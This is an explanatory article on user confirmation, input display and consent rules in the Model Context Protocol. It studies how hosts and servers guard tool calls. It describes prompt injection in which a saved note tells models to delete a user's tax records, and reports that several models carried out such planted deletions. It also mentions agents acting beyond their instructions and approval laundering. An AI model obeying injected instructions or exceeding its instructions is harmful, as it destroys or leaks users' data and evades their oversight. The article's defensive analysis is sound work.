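# Human confirmation and untrusted tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

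## How MCP connects a model to tools and where a person can be asked

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to connect language models to outside programs and data. A language model produces only text, so to search a database or delete a document, it needs an application to turn its output into a request to another program. MCP gives the application and the other program a common format for these requests, so a developer can build a connection to a calendar or bug tracker once and offer it to any application that supports the standard. The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing requests and replies as structured text.

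In July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software development kits (SDKs) close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the Claude directory had over 950 servers, with millions of daily users. The specification has had five revisions, each named by date: 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28, the current one. The date marks the last change that broke compatibility with older software, according to Model Context Protocol's versioning notes. Past revisions are final, but the maintainers may still amend the current one in compatible ways without changing its date.

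### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program, a code editor or an application a company has built for its own staff. It runs the model and forwards the model's requests. A server is a program that offers tools and data to hosts, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a component inside the host that talks only to that server. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates two clients when it connects to two servers, one for the error-tracking service Sentry and one for local files. The specification often writes "client" or "application" when describing a duty that only the host as a whole can carry out, such as showing something on a screen.

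Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a principle that servers should be extremely easy to build, and it leaves the complicated work to the host, including enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The host also keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs and have no view of the other servers connected to the same host. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a server usually has little information about why it received a request.

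### The path of one call

For example, a small server for personal notes offers `search_notes`, which finds notes containing a phrase, `add_note`, which saves a new note, and `delete_note`, which permanently deletes one. A user has connected the server to a chat application and asks the assistant to delete the old draft of a talk.

Before the model can use any of the tools, the host has to learn what they are. Its client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a list of definitions. The one for `delete_note` might read:

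```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "title": "Delete a note",
  "description": "Permanently deletes one note, given its ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The name identifies the tool within its server, and the optional title is a more readable label for display. The description explains what the tool does in ordinary language, and the model uses it to decide whether the tool fits the task. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types, here a single text string. The annotations are optional fields that describe the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy some. A definition can also include icons and a schema for the tool's output.

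The server's developer writes the whole tool definition. The host can't tell from what the server sends whether the description and annotations match the code that will run. It can check that a call's arguments fit the schema, but the schema also comes from the server.

The host gathers the definitions from every connected server and passes them to the model along with the user's message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, in revision 2026-07-28, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself on the strength of the conversation. In this case it would probably choose `search_notes` first, read the matching notes with their IDs, and then choose `delete_note` with one of those IDs. At this stage the choice is still only model output, and the note is untouched. The host picks up the output, works out which server the tool belongs to, and has the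 client send a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "note_id": "n-204" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and arguments, and the host added the rest of the request. In the current revision, every request must state the protocol version and what the client can do, because the client and server no longer establish these in an opening handshake.

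The server validates the inputs, deletes the note and returns a result, usually a line of text with a flag that marks success or failure. The host passes the result to the model, which either reports to the user or picks another tool. Failures also go back to the model, so if no note has the ID `n-204`, the model can use the error message to correct itself and try again. One sentence from the user can therefore start a chain of calls, with the model choosing each next call based on the last result. The user sees only the calls and results that the host displays.

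### Two points where a person can be asked

A person can stop the deletion at either of two points, both described in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of approval in MCP software (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The first is in the host, after the model has chosen `delete_note` and before the host sends the `tools/call` request. The host holds the call, shows the user a confirmation prompt, and sends the request only if the user allows it. If the user refuses, the notes server receives nothing about the proposed deletion.

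The later point is in the server, after the request arrives but before the code acts on the note. The server can't display a question in the chat application itself, so it asks through the host, using a mechanism the specification calls elicitation. It returns an unfinished result marked `input_required` that contains the question. The host shows the question to the user, then sends the call again with the answer attached. In the July announcement from Model Context Protocol, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, described how a tool could use elicitation to check with the user before running a query that would delete data or creating a project that costs money. The server can use elicitation only if the host has declared support for it, as it does in the last line of the `_meta` block above.

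The two points at which a person can be asked operate independently. Yao and colleagues write that "the server cannot see whether the host prompted", and the request format shows why. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the protocol fields that accompany a client's request. The version and capabilities are required, while the client's name and a logging level are optional. None of these fields records an approval, so the notes server receives the same message whether the user carefully considered a deletion or never saw it. The declared capability shows that the host can relay a question, but not whether it has asked one of its own.

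According to the same document, implementations SHOULD NOT rely on a client's name for security decisions, because clients report their own names and the protocol does not verify them. A server that skips the question when the name matches an application known to prompt would go against this advice.

So the author of the notes server has to guess whether the host will ask for confirmation. If the server always asks, people whose host also asks must answer twice for every deletion, but if it never asks, people whose host has no prompt lose the note without being asked. The host has a similar problem, because a tool definition has no field for declaring that the server will ask. By the time the server's question arrives, the host has already decided whether to show its own.

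### How a harmful call arises

The simplest cause is that the model misread the task. The user wanted to delete the old draft, the search returned two notes with similar titles, and the model passed on the wrong note's ID. There was no attack, and the host and server both worked as intended.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the model reads to make it act on the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the user's request and the results of tools reach the model together as text, and models do not reliably distinguish them. Suppose the user saved a web page as a note, and the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to delete certain other notes. When `search_notes` returns the page, the model may follow that instruction and call `delete_note` on notes the user never mentioned.

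Yao and colleagues tested almost exactly this case on a server they built with a `delete_note` tool. The user asked to delete one note, "old draft", but the returned list of notes included an added instruction to delete the user's tax records too. They ran five low-cost models through four SDKs for building AI agents, none of which asks for approval by default. Four of the models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never attempted it. Individual results for those four ranged from 10 to 215 deletions in 240 runs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model, and low-cost models may well be easier to mislead than the strongest ones. A firmer result is that when the server only annotated the tool as destructive, all 180 of the planted deletions that models attempted succeeded.

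The third cause is a dishonest server, whose tools do something other than what their definitions describe. A `search_notes` tool described as a harmless lookup could send every note to a stranger. The model would have chosen sensibly, and the user would have had no reason to refuse the search. Yao and colleagues assume an honest server and an honest host, so their measurements do not cover this case.

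A confirmation prompt from the host works only if the host holds the call until the user answers and shows the call's inputs accurately. The prompt can then be enough to guard against a misread task or a prompt injection, provided the user reads and understands it. Understanding it may be hard, because the call in the example contains only the ID `n-204`, which most users probably wouldn't recognize. The prompt is weaker protection against a dishonest server. The server doesn't control the prompt, and the user can always refuse, but what the user knows about the tool comes from the server's own description.

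A question from the server can be better informed. The server can look up `n-204` and ask whether to delete "Talk, final version", so the user notices the mistake. But the server has to ask and respect the answer, and a dishonest server will do neither. The host also has to put the question to a person and return what that person chose. Yao and colleagues insist that the decision has to come from outside the model. Some servers give a tool an extra `confirm` argument that must be set to true before anything happens, but the model fills in the arguments, so it can set this one without asking anyone.

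### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean

The specification addresses these risks with rules of very different strength, marked by capitalised words. These words are defined in two documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The older document, RFC 2119, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but whoever does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY means the item is optional. Software that leaves out a MAY feature still has to work with software that includes it, and vice versa.

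Bradner also asks authors to use these words sparingly, where two programs need a rule to work together or where behaviour could cause harm. `tools/call` works just as well without a confirmation prompt, so making one compulsory would have to be justified by the risk of harm.

RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), clarifies that the key words in RFC 2119 have their special meanings only when written in all capitals. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, revision 2025-11-25, adopts this restriction, giving the key words their defined meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". A lowercase "must" keeps its everyday meaning.

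The same revision includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lowercase "must". Under the specification's own rule of interpretation, this is not an absolute requirement, so the sentence does not strictly forbid the chat application to forward `delete_note` before the user has agreed, though a quick reading may suggest that it does. The capitalised wording on the same subject, that a human able to deny tool calls SHOULD always be in the loop, also leaves room for exceptions.

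## What a host should show before a tool runs

The tools page of Model Context Protocol revision 2026-07-28 has six rules about what a host shows or asks, including the one about denying tool calls. Four are in a warning near the top of the page, and the other two are in a list of security considerations at the end. All six use the keyword SHOULD.

| Place on the page | Who has the duty | What the rule covers |
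|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nobody named | A human in the loop who can deny tool calls |
| Warning | Applications | An interface that makes clear which tools the model has |
| Warning | Applications | A clear visual indicator when a tool runs |
| Warning | Applications | Confirmation prompts for operations |
| Security list | Clients | Confirmation for sensitive operations |
| Security list | Clients | A display of the tool inputs before the call goes to the server |

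"Applications" and "clients" both mean the host here, because only the host has a user interface. A settings page that lists every connected tool would satisfy the rule on exposed tools, as long as the host updates it when a server's tools change. A line such as "Using search_notes" in the chat is enough for the visual indicator, but it appears as the call goes out, which is usually too late to stop a deletion. Only a confirmation prompt or a display of the inputs gives the user something to act on before the call.

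The developer decides how to present this. According to the same page, the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so the question could appear in a dialog box, on a command line or as a phone notification.

In the security list, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but every item for clients is a SHOULD. Clients do face absolute requirements elsewhere on the page. Over HTTP, for instance, a client MUST reject a tool whose definition contains an invalid instruction for copying an argument into a message header. Yet a host has some freedom over whether to show the user a private message before sending it. RFC 2119's advice on when to use the keywords explains part of the difference, because two programs may fail to communicate if they disagree about headers, but not if one of them skips a prompt.

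### Why the inputs matter

Tool inputs are the data that leaves the host. A server cannot see the conversation, so most of what a call reveals about the user is in the arguments the model wrote. If the model copies part of a medical history into a search query, whoever runs the search server now has it, even though the tool is read-only.

The stated reason for showing a tool's inputs to the user is "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning the movement of data to someone who should not have it. Accidental exfiltration happens when the model includes more data than the task needs. Malicious exfiltration could start with a prompt injection, or with a server whose input schema has a field for information the tool doesn't need. In each case, a user could notice the extra data in the inputs before the server receives the call, after which the host can't take the data back.

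Unlike the neighbouring rule on confirmation, this one is not limited to sensitive operations. A host that decides not to ask for confirmation before searches should therefore still show what each search sends.

A server can also mark an argument for copying into an HTTP header, where load balancers and other equipment along the route can read it. Developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal information this way, but no rule requires the host to tell the user when an argument will be copied.

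### The lower-case "must" in the overview

The overview at the front of the Model Context Protocol specification is much firmer. In revision 2025-11-25, it states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That sentence was still in the draft of the current revision on the official site in June 2026 and in the draft of 14 July, two weeks before the release.

Readers easily miss that "must" is in lower case. In a blog post about revision 2025-11-25, Changkun quotes the sentence with a capitalised "MUST", which turns it into an absolute requirement.

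Lower case alone doesn't prove that the maintainers meant the sentence as advice, because RFC 8174 allows text to be normative without using the key words. The surrounding text is better evidence. The sentence belongs to a list of key principles, which also says that users must understand all data access and operations. No software can guarantee that a user understands something, so the list can hardly be a set of testable requirements. Directly after the list, the maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and add that implementors SHOULD build robust consent and authorization flows. The most natural reading is that consent is the goal, and that the duty placed on implementors is to build those flows, with the force of a SHOULD.

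Under the same list of principles, hosts must (again in lower case) obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to servers. This applies directly to tool inputs. A user who agrees to a tool call without seeing its inputs has consented to the action but may not know which data the server will receive.

### Whether a host may approve everything

A host that forwards every tool call without asking the user does not violate any MUST in these rules. Under Bradner's test for departing from a SHOULD, it conforms only if its developers had valid reasons in their particular circumstances and weighed the implications.

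A developer testing a notes server with invented notes has a valid reason to skip the prompts, but saving work is not a valid reason for a company to leave them out of a chat application connected to its customers' real mail accounts. The phrase "particular circumstances" also counts against making automatic approval the default, because a developer who ships that default to everyone doesn't know which servers people will connect or what data they have.

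The test depends on what the developer considered, which outsiders can't observe. No message in the protocol records the developer's reasons, and no rule requires the developer to publish them. Two hosts could therefore behave identically even though only one conforms. Yao and colleagues conclude that the specification calls for confirmation prompts "but mandates no enforcement", which fairly describes the situation in practice.

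A host that approves tool calls automatically should still list its tools, indicate when one runs and display the inputs. A host that does this and lets users turn on confirmation prompts follows much more of the specification than one that runs tools silently.

### Where the wording allows different readings

The warning at the top of the tools page recommends confirmation prompts for "operations", while the security list recommends them for "sensitive operations" and the specification doesn't define "sensitive". A host that prompts the user before every call satisfies both rules. A host that prompts only before deletions and payments may satisfy the security list but not the warning, unless "operations" in the warning also means only sensitive ones.

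It also isn't obvious which operations are sensitive. The word could cover both deleting a note, which destroys the user's data, and searching with a private phrase, which discloses it. Yao and colleagues faced a similar problem in their study, where they counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Even with a written guide and access to the code, the two AI models that labelled the tools agreed on this for only 89% of them. Two people then checked a sample. Of the 56 tools they were sure about, they disagreed with the models' label on five, whose actions they considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A host usually has less information, since it sees a tool's definition but not its code.

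The ability to deny a call may also differ from a prompt that holds the call until the user answers. A stop button or a settings page for switching tools off gives the user some power to intervene. But a stop button works only if the user presses it before the server acts, and a deletion can take a fraction of a second. To deny something usually means to refuse it before it happens, which favours a prompt that waits for an answer. The text does not cover a prompt that counts down and approves the call if nobody responds. Such a prompt gives the user a chance to refuse, but it also approves the call when nobody is there to see it.

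Similarly, a host could show the inputs on the screen and send the call a moment later. This fits the literal wording but does little for the stated purpose, because the user has no time to notice a leak and stop it. The inputs also don't have to appear in the prompt, so a host could ask its question in a dialog box and put the inputs in a log panel behind it. A developer who takes the purpose seriously would show the question and the inputs together and hold the call until the user answers.

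Standing permissions are harder to judge. The code editor Zed lets the user allow or deny a request once, or choose "always", according to Zed's *Tool permissions*. For some tools the user can limit "always" to inputs that match a pattern, but for an MCP tool it covers every call. Someone who picks "always" when asked about a harmless message to a colleague also approves every later message the tool sends, whoever receives it.

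The overview may well allow a host to ask permission only once per tool. It requires consent before invoking "any tool", and the next line in its list is about users understanding what each tool does before they authorize its use. The tools page, however, refers to denying "tool invocations", which are individual calls. On this reading, the overview's lower-case "must" requires less than the tools page's SHOULD. A user who can withdraw a standing permission keeps some ability to deny, but nobody decides about the particular call. The display rule has no exception for tools the user has already allowed, so the host should keep showing inputs after it stops asking for permission.

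### One message and three prompts

Suppose a user at a small company asks the assistant to send a supplier the agenda for Thursday's meeting. The model reads the user's planning notes and proposes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "dana@supplier.example",
    "body": "Hi Dana, here is the agenda for Thursday. 1. Delivery dates ...",
    "attachment": {
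      "filename": "agenda.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf",
      "data": "JVBERi0xLjcK..."
    }
  }
}
```

The full body is about 3,000 characters long. It starts with the agenda, but the model has copied in the whole planning note, and the last paragraph gives the highest price the company is willing to pay. The attachment is the internal version of the agenda, with comments. Neither mistake came from an attack, and the user would refuse the call if they saw either one.

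The host could show only the prompt "Allow send_message?" It could add a shortened version of the inputs, such as the recipient, the first 80 characters of the message body and the file name. Or it could show the inputs in full, with the message body in a scrollable box.

| Rule or mistake | Tool name only | Shortened inputs | Full inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a human deny the call? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
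| Does the host prompt for confirmation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the host show the tool inputs? | No | In part | Yes |
| Does the user consent explicitly? | To the tool, without its data | To the tool and some of its data | To the tool and all its data |
| Could the user notice a wrong recipient? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could the user notice the price? | No | No | Yes, by reading to the end |
| Could the user notice the wrong attachment? | No | No | Only if the host opens the file |

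All three prompts satisfy the rules on denial and confirmation, so a developer who followed only those rules could show just the tool name. Only the display rule requires the host to show anything about this particular message. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers a range of approval prompts and finds that those with minimal information, such as "Allow this action?" without context, leave users "essentially guessing".

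The shortened prompt is a borderline case because the rule doesn't specify whether showing part of an input is enough. Few people will read 3,000 characters in a dialog box, and the recipient is easier to check when it isn't surrounded by text. But the host also sends the hidden part of the message, which in this case contains the mistake. A reasonable compromise is a short view that shows how much text is hidden and lets the user open the rest before answering.

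When a host offers to install a local server in one click, Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* says it must show the exact command "without truncation". A comparable rule covers showing the full address when a server sends the user to a web page. The rule on tool inputs is less exact and has no such phrase.

### What counts as showing the inputs

How to display encoded data is also left open. The attachment's `data` field is in Base64, which represents a file's bytes as plain text. A host that prints the field shows every character the server will receive, but the user can't tell what the document says. A preview of the decoded document would be far more useful, but it would show the host's interpretation of the data rather than the data itself. Ordinary text can have a milder form of this problem, since some characters are invisible and a host that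 applies formatting may display something different from the raw text it sends.

How to show nested values is also an open question. The attachment is an object inside the arguments, and a compact prompt might reduce it to "attachment: 3 fields". Field order matters on a small screen, where a long body above the recipient pushes the address out of view. JSON gives an object's fields no meaningful order, so the host can choose one, but the specification contains no guidance on which to choose.

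The user also needs to know which server will receive the data. Tool names are unique only within a server, so two connected servers could each offer a tool called `search`, and a prompt showing only that name would be ambiguous. The tools page warns that server names may not be unique either. To avoid collisions, it recommends a fix such as adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but it does not present this as a rule about prompts.

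The display rule also does not state that the host must send exactly the call it showed, though most developers would assume it must. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

The same paper argues more broadly that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. If the recipient in the example were a mailing list, the prompt would show its address but not its members. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, describes a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports.

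Some of the specification's design advice makes inputs harder to read. When a tool must keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the server can give the model an identifier to pass back later. The specification advises developers to consider opaque identifiers, because those that reveal their internal structure encourage guessing. This is sensible for security, but a prompt to pay for basket `bsk_a1b2c3` is as hard to judge as one to delete note `n-204`, even when the host fully follows the display rule.

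### Prompts that people approve unread

Even a good prompt is of little use if the user approves it without reading it, and there is strong evidence that this is common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The figure alone doesn't prove inattention, as most of the commands were probably safe. An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the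 same commands.

These numbers call for some caution. Anthropic published them to support making its classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they were judging shell commands, which may be harder to read than a message to a supplier. Still, these differences seem unlikely to raise 13.6% to a dependable level of protection. The decline during a session also suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

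Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They surely rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because the plans were dangerous. But the gap fits the idea that people pay more attention when questions are occasional and concern something they care about. This is an argument for the narrower rule of prompting on sensitive operations rather than on every call.

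Tired users also turn the prompts off. In the incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 cases, and the paper attributes its use to users wanting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A host that inferred a standing permission from a long run of approvals could therefore assume consent the user did not mean to give.

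Anthropic's solution, auto mode, takes most of these decisions away from the user. Its classifier checks each call that the permission rules have not already settled. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. No human decides on the calls the classifier allows, which departs from the confirmation rules but is close to what SHOULD is meant to allow, since the company compared the alternatives and published its reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

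The evidence is a much weaker objection to showing inputs than to prompting users. An unread prompt takes a click and some attention, while inputs displayed in the conversation require almost no effort from the user and remain available when something looks wrong.

### The case for SHOULD over MUST

Requiring a prompt before every call would rule out useful software. A company might run an agent overnight to sort its error reports, when nobody is awake to answer. Under a MUST, the host would have to refuse every call or stop conforming, even if the agent could reach only one server and its work were easy to undo. When users are present, a strict rule would prompt them so often about harmless lookups that they would get used to approving without reading. Yao and colleagues name prompt volume as the drawback of asking more widely. A MUST would also be no easier to check than the present rule,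 because the server can't detect whether the host asked.

But because confirmation is only a SHOULD, users can't infer much about it from a claim that an application supports MCP. One host may ask for approval before every message while another never asks, and most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review with little transparency. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, every action covered by a permission policy needed approval, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permission policies for that browser.

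A narrower MUST would avoid most of these problems. The specification could require every host to offer an approval setting, without requiring it to be on. It could also require any host that shows a prompt to let the user see the complete inputs from that prompt. Neither rule would add prompts or stop an overnight job. The maintainers already accept absolute requirements for consent in some cases, such as one-click installation. A compulsory dialog is a small burden there because installation happens once per server, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day.

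### Human review inside an organisation

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) adds practical advice for companies that can't accept optional prompts. The coalition's contributors include staff from Google, IBM and Anthropic, and its governing board approved the paper on 8 January 2026. The paper covers the June and November 2025 revisions of the specification. It treats the specification's approval rule as a recommendation and lists missing or insufficient consent checks as a separate threat.

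According to the paper, hosts generally let users disable the confirmation prompt. It says an organisation that considers this risk unacceptable can either require hosts with a locked configuration, which keeps the prompt on and which ordinary users can't change, or have the server ask for confirmation through elicitation. A locked setting closes a gap in the specification, because a tired employee can't turn the prompt off. But it doesn't make that employee read the prompts, and people who would have turned them off now have more to click through.

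The Coalition for Secure AI's paper also lists consent fatigue as a threat, in which a flood of prompts leads people to approve dangerous actions blindly. It advises against relying solely on the user for safety. Requests that matter for security should state clearly what the user is agreeing to and what will follow. The paper also recommends tools with a single, narrow purpose, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. This should also make approval easier, since a customer number in a prompt is simpler to check than a page of database code.

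The paper's advice on logging is more detailed than the specification's. Under the specification, clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, but the tools page doesn't list what to record. The coalition recommends that hosts, clients and servers all be able to log which tools the model chose, with which parameters and in response to which prompt. With such a log, the company could find out afterwards that the model had sent the price in its message to the supplier, and which request led to it. The log would also contain the price, so the company would have to protect the log as carefully as the original note.

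## Consent when a server is added or its tools change

Before the model can call a tool, someone has to add the server that offers it. For a remote server, this usually means giving the host a web address and signing in. For a local server, it means letting the host run a program on the user's machine, and in this case the maintainers say the host MUST obtain consent.

### Why a launch command is code execution

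For each local server, the host stores a command and its arguments. To connect, it runs the command much as if the user had typed it into a terminal, then exchanges messages with the program that starts. Visual Studio Code's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* gives an example that launches a browser-control server with the command `npx` and the arguments `-y` and `@microsoft/mcp-server-playwright`. `npx` downloads and runs JavaScript packages. The `-y` argument skips `npx`'s own confirmation prompt before installing, and the second argument names the package.

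All of this happens before the host asks for a list of tools, so no confirmation prompt for a tool call can prevent it. Unless the host restricts it, the program can do whatever the host can do, which often includes reading the user's files. The command doesn't have to start a server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker could hide malicious code in the command itself or in the package it downloads.

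### What the host must show

With one-click installation, the user follows a link or presses a button and the host fills in the configuration. This is convenient, but the user may never see the command. *Security Best Practices* therefore gives hosts that offer it the following duties:

| What the host does | Keyword |
|---|---|
| Shows the exact command without truncation, including arguments and parameters | MUST |
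| Identifies the step as potentially dangerous because it executes code | MUST |
| Requires explicit approval before proceeding | MUST |
| Lets the user cancel | MUST |
| Highlights risky patterns, such as commands that delete files | SHOULD |
| Warns about access to sensitive places, such as login keys | SHOULD |
| Warns that the server has the same privileges as the host | SHOULD |
| Runs the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges | SHOULD |

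The absolute duties come from *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, a July 2025 proposal (Delimarsky, 2025). It also forbids the host to proceed unless the user consents, so the server must remain uninstalled if the dialog closes unanswered.

Before version 1.3, a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, left the arguments out of its installation dialog, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. For a server launched through `npx`, users could not see from the dialog which package was about to run. Delimarsky's proposal, created a week before Cursor released the fix, names Cursor as a host that already had a consent dialog.

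These duties cover only one-click setup of local servers. They don't protect a person who types a command into a configuration file, though that person has at least seen the command. Whether the duties are binding is also less clear than the page's keywords suggest. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) appeared in revision 2025-06-18, but the current version is among the site's tutorials and has no revision date. Delimarsky's proposal has final status on the standards track, which supports treating the duties as binding, but its abstract describes them as "a best practice".

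A user who sees the complete command still learns little about the code it runs. The remaining risks Delimarsky lists include commands that look legitimate and users who approve despite the warning. A sandbox limits the damage in both cases. Visual Studio Code offers one on macOS and Linux that lets the user restrict a server to certain folders and web domains. But once the sandbox is on, the editor approves the server's tool calls automatically, so a sandboxed notes server that can write to the notes folder could delete the wrong note without a prompt.

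### An approval that outlived the configuration

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported a second flaw in Cursor, which asked the user to approve each server entry only once and tied that approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command or arguments under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking. Teams often keep MCP configuration files in a shared code repository, so anyone who could edit the file could run code on the machines of colleagues who had approved the earlier, harmless version.

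The flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.2, which is high. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In their tests of the new version, any change to an entry, even one added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

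This fix goes further than the written rules. *Security Best Practices* requires the dialog before a host connects a "new" local server through one-click setup, and Delimarsky writes that servers already installed continue to work and only new installation flows need the consent step. An edit to an approved entry is neither a new server nor a new installation, so the written rules don't require the dialog for it.

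Visual Studio Code also asks the user to confirm trust when a server's configuration changes, unless the user starts the server directly from the configuration file. *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that servers configured in a project can start without their own trust prompt once the user trusts the project, and it advises people to check the server commands first. That check helps less if a colleague later changes a command.

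### How a host learns that tools have changed

A server's tools can change while its configuration stays the same. The `npx` command above doesn't specify a version, so it can run a new release of the package even though the line the user approved hasn't changed. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time.

Under revision 2026-07-28 of the specification, a server's set of tools MAY change over time but MUST NOT differ between connections. When the list changes, a server that has declared the `listChanged` capability SHOULD send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message to each subscribed client. The host then sends `tools/list` again and receives the current definitions.

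Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) specifies that a client has to request notices of tool list changes by sending `subscriptions/listen` with `toolsListChanged` set to true. The server MUST NOT send kinds of notice the client has not requested, and its acknowledgement shows which kinds it will send. If the connection to a local server breaks, the client MUST subscribe again. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python SDK, the SDK does not replay missed notices, so a client that has lost the stream also has to fetch the tool list.

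The notice doesn't specify which tool changed or how. The host can find out only by keeping the old definitions and comparing them with the new ones. It is also slightly unclear whether a rewritten description counts as a change. The tools page refers to changes in "the list of available tools", which could mean only additions and removals, while the subscriptions page refers to tools changing. The broader reading seems more sensible, because the list consists of full definitions.

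### Cached lists and late discovery

Revision 2026-07-28 also lets a host reuse a tool list it fetched earlier. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires every complete `tools/list` result to include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the client may consider the list fresh. This affects when a host can notice that an approved tool has changed, though the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it as a minor change.

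Suppose the host fetches the notes server's list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or five minutes, and the developer changes `delete_note` at 10:01. A subscribed host should get a notice, which makes its cached list stale at once. A host without a subscription can keep using the old list until 10:05. After that, it fetches a new list only when it next needs one, since clients SHOULD NOT treat the time limit as a signal to poll. If the fetch fails because the network is down, the client MAY keep using the stale list.

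During this gap, tool calls reach the new code. The `tools/call` request has no field that identifies the definition the host was using. At 10:03 the user could therefore read the old description in a prompt, approve the call and trigger the new behaviour.

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the field, rates the risk of a malicious server setting an excessively long time limit as minimal, because clients can ignore the hint or fetch the list early. That seems right for a dishonest server, which could change a tool's code without changing its definition anyway. The delay matters more when an honest developer corrects a mistake. If the developer had wrongly marked a destructive tool as read-only, a host that caches the list for a day may keep treating the tool as read-only for up to a day after the correction.

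Hosts can easily avoid most of this. Clients can choose whether to honour the hint, as the MCP Python SDK's *Caching hints* page confirms, and servers built with that SDK send a `ttlMs` of 0 by default, so the list is stale immediately. A host could also fetch a new list just before offering the user a standing permission, whatever the time limit.

### Whether a change requires fresh consent

No rule in revision 2026-07-28 requires a host to ask for consent again when a tool's description, schema or annotations change. According to the tools page, the server is expected to announce the change, and the sequence shown there ends with the client fetching the new list. The caching rules cover how old a list may be and don't address user consent.

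The best argument for a duty to ask again is the overview's principle that users should understand a tool before they authorize it, since someone who approved the old description may not understand the new one. The "should" in that principle is lower-case, so asking again is good practice rather than a strict obligation.

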